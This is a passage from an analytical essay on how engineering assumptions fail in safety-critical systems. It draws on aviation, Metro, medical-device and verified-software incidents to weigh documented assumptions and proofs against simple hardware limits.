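The system relied on the assumption that an aircraft on the runway soon presses on both landing gear legs or spins its wheels, and that assumption failed. Airbus had deliberately programmed the conditions that depend on it, but pilots had little help in working out when it might fail. The airline's manual allowed an extra 20 knots and gave no method for calculating the longer landing distance, although it included corrections for smaller effects such as air pressure and icing.

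The Warsaw accident supports the sceptic less than it first seems to. Investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause, and said the braking logic and the manual had also affected what the crew did. The tailwind was about 18 knots at touchdown, above the aircraft's limit of 10. The control tower's wind figures were out of date, but a cockpit display showed the wind. The braking logic worked as designed, but the crew had exceeded the separate limit on tailwind, and a landing within that limit might have ended safely.

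### A missing train at Fort Totten

On 22 June 2009 a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people, including the operator of the moving train. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), describes how the control system was supposed to keep trains apart.

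Engineers had divided the line into electrical sections called *track circuits*. A transmitter sends a coded signal into the rails at one end of a section, and a receiver picks it up at the other. A train's wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal away from the receiver, so a missing signal means a train is present. The control system uses this information to send each train a speed command. The interface invariant is that a train running automatically stays at or below the commanded speed, and the requirement is that trains do not collide.

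The circuit was meant to be *fail-safe*, meaning that a failed part should leave the system in a safe state. If a wire breaks or a transmitter dies, the signal disappears, the section appears occupied, and the trains behind it stop. This protects passengers as long as faults can only remove a signal, but at Fort Totten a fault created one. An amplifier in the transmitter produced an unwanted oscillation that resembled the real signal and travelled through the metal equipment racks to the receiver. Five days before the accident, technicians had replaced a component and raised the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 per cent. The new setting was within the equipment's specification, but it made the false signal strong enough for the receiver to accept.

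From then on the circuit missed almost every train. Trains lost their speed commands as they crossed the section, but their momentum carried them into the next one, where the system detected them again. On 22 June a slow-moving train stopped entirely inside the faulty section. The system had already commanded the following train to stop. Thirty-nine seconds later it commanded 55 miles per hour, and it kept doing so until the collision. The operator applied the emergency brake, but a curve and a fence had hidden the stationary train until it was too late.

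The moving train followed its speed commands. The operator of the stationary train had broken a different rule by driving manually, and had been going more slowly than the system allowed. The NTSB found that the circuit failed to detect trains whether they were driven manually or automatically, and that congestion could also have slowed a train running automatically.

The false assumption was that a signal at the receiver meant the track was empty. A consultant's 1980 analysis of possible collisions did not examine track circuit failures. The manufacturer knew that its amplifiers could oscillate continuously but considered this harmless because it had never been known to affect train detection. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had tested the equipment for the pulsing oscillation that caused the accident.

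The transit authority had stronger warnings. In 2005 another circuit, near Rosslyn station, failed to detect trains and nearly caused two collisions. Records later showed that it had been failing intermittently since at least 1988. Engineers then wrote a better test, but none of the technicians whom investigators interviewed after the Fort Totten collision knew about it. The control centre was also receiving about 3,000 alarms a week for occupied sections that appeared empty, and 5,000 for empty sections that appeared occupied. The alarms cleared themselves, and the NTSB concluded that their number would have desensitised the staff.

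A very small world model would have helped the control system here. The system calculated speed commands from the current state of the track and ignored where trains had been a moment earlier. Trains do not vanish from the middle of a line, so it is suspicious when a section becomes empty and no train enters the next one. Leaving out such a well-known fact about the world can make a simple rule more dangerous. The NTSB urged the authority to check for such disappearances in real time and issue alerts automatically. This check resembles the model monitor that Fulton and Platzer derive from a proof, and it needs no physics beyond the fact that trains move along the track.

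### Repeated commands on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added a function called MCAS to counter this. When a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the *stabiliser*, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS could act on the reading of a single sensor.

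A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Ejere on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people. On the Lion Air flight, one angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the other, and on the Ethiopian flight the difference reached 59 degrees. MCAS, an automated flight control function, responded to the false readings by pushing the nose down.

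MCAS had a command limit of 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement per activation. But if the pilots moved the stabiliser back and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS activated again after five seconds. According to the investigation findings reproduced by AirInsight, repeated activations could drive the stabiliser to its maximum deflection if the pilots did not correct each one adequately. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes.

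Limiting each command therefore did not limit their total. The insulin rule avoids this particular mistake because it adds up all the doses in four hours. A pump that limited each dose to 3 units but did not limit the number of doses would have the same weakness as MCAS.

Boeing relied on pilots to stop the movements from accumulating. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the company assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement, counter it with the ordinary controls, act at once to relieve the force on the control column, and follow memorised procedures. AirlineRatings reports that the assumed response time was three seconds, in line with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, and that the Lion Air pilots took longer.

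Unlike the assumption at Fort Totten, this one was written down. Boeing had used it in a formal hazard assessment and had tested pilots in a simulator. But the simulator moved the stabiliser without reproducing the sensor fault that might cause the movement. In the real flights, the same fault also shook the captain's control column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, so the pilots had to work out what was wrong amid signals that the pilots in the simulator never faced. The tests also left out repeated activations and the full 2.5-degree movement.

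The NTSB found that the pilots on three flights, the two that crashed and an earlier one that landed, did not respond as Boeing had assumed. According to DW, the Indonesian investigators said the assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong. An NTSB letter to the FAA identified the guidance itself as a safety issue, so other aircraft could have been approved on the same assumption.

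This complicates Nora Ammann's argument that assumptions are safer once people can audit them. Boeing had written the assumption down, and the regulator had approved an assessment based on it. An auditor who compared the assumption with the guidance would have found nothing wrong. Showing that it was false required putting ordinary pilots in a simulator with a broken sensor, all the resulting alarms and no advance warning.

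### False readings and false alarms in diabetes devices

Recent recalls show the same kinds of failure in devices like the insulin pump. In November 2025 Abbott began recalling certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors because they gave falsely low readings. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* reports 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem as of 7 January 2026. An earlier FDA notice listed 736 injuries and seven deaths as of 14 November 2025.

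The rule here was for people to base treatment on the sensor's reading, and following it could cause the harm. Someone who sees a false low reading may eat unneeded sugar or skip insulin they need. FDA describes the danger as coming from such decisions and does not attribute the injuries to automated pumps. But a pump that used the same reading could also withhold insulin, and its logged commands would still comply with any maximum-dose limit. The earlier safe-dose calculation allowed only for a sensor that reads too high, so it does not protect against one that reads too low.

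Everyone involved knew about this assumption. Abbott sold the sensors as a replacement for blood tests in treatment decisions, so accuracy was the product's main claim. The company's recall letter advised patients to use a blood glucose meter when a reading doesn't match their symptoms. This check is sensible, but it relies on the patient noticing a mismatch, and high glucose can develop without obvious symptoms at first.

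In a second recall, a protective function itself caused harm. Insulin pumps stop and sound an alarm when they detect an *occlusion*, a blockage that prevents insulin from flowing. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), a news summary of the regulator's notice, reports that some Tandem Mobi pumps falsely detected blockages and suspended insulin until the wearer acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. By 28 October 2026 Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths.

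The pumps followed their rule by stopping when they detected a blockage. The rule relied on the detection being right and on the wearer responding before the lack of insulin became dangerous. Somebody who sleeps through the alarm could go without insulin for hours. Even a guard that only stops delivery therefore requires evidence about how often it will stop by mistake.

### What had people recorded?

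| Case | Rule that held | Assumption that failed | Had anyone recorded it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | Spoilers and reversers deploy only after signs of ground contact | An aircraft on the runway soon loads both legs or spins its wheels | Partly, in the conditions Airbus programmed |
| Fort Totten | Trains keep to the commanded speed | A signal at the receiver means an empty track | The 1980 analysis left it out, but near-collisions in 2005 had exposed it |
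| 737 MAX | Each activation moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees at most | Pilots quickly recognise and counter the movement | Yes, in Boeing's hazard assessment |
| Glucose sensors | People treat according to the reading | The reading is close to the true value | Yes, in the product's stated purpose |
| Tandem pumps | Delivery stops when the pump detects a blockage | A detected blockage is real, and the wearer responds promptly | The recall summary gives no indication |

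The table gives little evidence that recording an assumption is enough to make it safe. The best-documented assumption about human behaviour was behind the two crashes with the most deaths. At Fort Totten, the organisation had good evidence four years before the accident that its assumption was false, and had designed a test for it. A written assumption helps only if somebody has the job of testing it under realistic conditions and the authority to stop the system when the assumption fails.

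Recording assumptions may still prevent many accidents. If an engineer writes down "the wearer may sleep through the alarm" and changes the design, nobody investigates the injuries that this prevents. Accident reports include only the assumptions that got past any existing checks, so we can't use them to work out how many the checks caught.

### When a crude limit worked

The Lion Air aircraft had the same sensor fault on its previous flight, with a different crew. According to the NTSB, the captain used two switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. When the captain reconnected the motor, the problem returned almost immediately, so the captain disconnected it again. The crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

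The switches worked because they did not depend on the sensor or on anything the software calculated from it. But they were crude, since they disconnected the motor from the pilots' own electric controls as well as from MCAS, and they needed a person to diagnose the problem in time. Flight data suggest that the Ethiopian crew used the same switches when the aircraft was already badly out of balance, and had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. The motor was apparently reconnected shortly before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

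Between 1985 and 1987, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses of radiation to six patients, some of whom died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard investigation in 1993. One software error allowed the machine to fire with a dangerous combination of settings when an operator corrected the treatment settings quickly. An earlier machine, the Therac-20, had the same error, but its hardware interlocks automatically prevented overdoses.

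The previous model, the Therac-20, had the same software error, but it also had independent electrical and mechanical *interlocks* that blocked the beam if the machine was in an unsafe state. New students learning to use the machine at a teaching centre in Chicago entered unusual sequences of commands, which blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers. This was a nuisance, but no patients were harmed. The makers of the Therac-25 had left out many of these interlocks and relied on software instead.

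This is the clearest evidence here in favour of command rules. The interlocks required no understanding of the software and no model of a patient's tumour, and they worked even when the main controller was wrong. They still relied on a judgement about which beams are dangerous, but physicists understood that much better than anyone did the software. The limit was also far from any useful treatment, so it did not need to be precise.

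The Therac-20 also shows why such successes are hard to count. Its interlocks hid the software error so well that the older machine's good record made the software look safe. A blown fuse is usually repaired without the kind of published investigation that follows a death, so there are probably many more cases in which a simple limit worked than the published record contains.

### Missing denominators

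Accident reports also leave out how often people relied on the same assumption without harm. The faulty circuit at Fort Totten failed to detect trains for five days before a collision, and the one at Rosslyn had been failing for at least 17 years before its near-collisions. Counting accidents would therefore greatly understate how often the assumption was false. The Warsaw overrun, taken alone, would overstate it, because the same landing logic had worked on a great many ordinary landings that the report does not count.

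The figures for glucose sensors don't provide an injury rate. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* reports that the problem affected about 3 million sensors, and that about 60 of the more than 700 injuries known at the time, and none of the deaths, happened in the United States. The 3 million may include only American sensors, in which case dividing the worldwide injuries by that number would be meaningless. The small American share is also hard to interpret, because other countries may have had more of the faulty sensors, or their patients and doctors may have been more likely to report an injury.

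The totals also grow as people report past events. The number of serious injuries rose by 124 in less than eight weeks, a period that included Abbott's letter telling customers to stop using the sensors. Some of those injuries may have happened earlier and been reported only after the publicity. The 1,248 injuries reported for the Tandem pump do not show that it was more dangerous than the sensors, because the two recalls involve different devices and unknown numbers of users.

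### Counting causes

The best-known survey of faults in industrial control systems, first published by the UK's Health and Safety Executive in 1995, sorted 34 incidents by their main cause. The specification was the main cause in 44 per cent of them, and changes made after the system entered service in about 21 per cent. Design and implementation accounted for 15 per cent, operation and maintenance for another 15, and installation and commissioning for 6.

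A proof that software meets its specification mainly addresses implementation errors, so it could have addressed at most about a seventh of these incidents, which favours the sceptic. However, specification errors can also occur because engineers forget to state something they know, rather than because they believe something false about the world. And 34 incidents are too few to support precise percentages, since moving three of them into a different category would change that category's share by almost 9 percentage points.

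Assigning accidents to these categories also requires judgement. The official report on the Warsaw accident could support classifying it as a specification error, because the logic allowed for too few kinds of landing, or as an operating error, because the crew landed with too much tailwind.

In 1993, Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory studied 387 software errors in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Most of the errors that could affect safety arose because the written requirements differed from what the spacecraft needed to work, or because programmers misunderstood how their software connected with the rest of the system. Few were simple coding mistakes inside a single part of the program.

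Lutz counted errors that engineers found during integration and system testing, when they put the parts together. Programmers had already tested the parts separately and removed many coding mistakes, so the remaining errors were more likely to concern requirements and connections between parts. The study is good evidence about the errors that remain after ordinary testing, but it does not show that coding mistakes were originally rare or that a proof at the earlier stage would have been wasted effort.

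### Bugs in verified software

A more direct test is to look for faults in software that its developers have already proved correct with computer-checked proofs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) did this in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, which covers three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A *distributed system* runs on several computers that keep copies of the same data, so that the service survives if one of them crashes. The computers follow a *protocol*, a set of rules for keeping their copies consistent, and programmers often make mistakes in implementing one.

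Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs by reading the code, testing it with faulty networks and disks, and checking whether a bug in one system also appeared in the others.

| Where they found bugs | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The *shim layer*, unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
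| Verification tools | 3 | If the program that checks proofs crashed, another tool reported that the software had passed |
| Specification | 2 | A check tested a condition that was already certain to be true |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the shim layer could make a server crash or hang. Most came from false assumptions about things outside the proof. For example, Chapar's servers sent updates to one another by a method that can lose or duplicate messages, but the proof assumed a reliable network. A duplicated message could overwrite newer data with older data. When Fonseca and colleagues reported this, the developers replied that the guarantee holds as long as communication has the properties the proof requires. This is correct, but users could still lose data.

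The bugs in the tools and specifications could let a faulty server pass verification, though they did not make the current servers fail. Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated one of these bugs by changing seven lines of IronFleet to disable the feature that stops the system from carrying out the same request twice. The altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers did not consider this a bug, because they had never meant the specification to guarantee that feature, and they added a comment to make this clear.

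Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the search and found no mistakes in the protocols, though they looked specifically for them. They also examined a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger, have far more users and do many more things. Still, the difference in protocol bugs is encouraging for verification.

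All 16 bugs in the study were in things the proofs took for granted, as the sceptic would expect. In the defender's favour, the researchers found none in the hardest part of the software, and the bugs were concentrated in a small area. The shim layers and similar connecting parts typically came to a few hundred lines of code, while the whole systems had between 20,000 and 54,000. In this case the proofs moved the problem somewhere much easier to search, and a set of tests that Fonseca and colleagues aimed only at those parts detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

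Verdi could crash when one computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, because a piece of code ran out of memory. A tool had generated that code from a verified program. The proof was correct, but it covered only the answers the code would give, not the memory it would need. We can therefore say only that the proved part was free of the faults that the proof ruled out.

The count also depends on where the researchers looked. They concentrated on the source code and specifications and excluded faults in the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier, so the count is no evidence that those parts were sound. Three research prototypes are also a small sample, though a study of a different kind of software had similar results. Fonseca and colleagues report that another team found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, the programs that translate code into a form a computer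 can run. Eleven of those bugs were in CompCert, which has a proof of correctness. That team also concluded that verification reduces bugs but does not replace testing.

The bugs in the unverified systems suggest that a proof of the protocol alone would prevent few faults. Of the 555 bugs sampled, only 12, about 2 per cent, were in the protocols, while 160 were in management tools and 230 in data storage. Protocol bugs may do more damage than most, so their share may understate their importance, but an operator who wanted fewer faults overall would have to extend the proofs to other parts of the system or test those parts more thoroughly.

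An insulin pump with a proved dose limit also has a shim layer, the code that reads the clock, converts units of insulin into motor turns and preserves the dose log when the battery runs out. If the log is lost during a restart, the guard may calculate its limit as if the wearer had received no insulin for four hours and allow the full amount again. Engineers can find such faults as Fonseca and colleagues did, by cutting the power, corrupting the memory and repeating messages thousands of times on a bench. They can't test assumptions about the wearer's response to insulin that way, so those still require clinical studies and monitoring in use.
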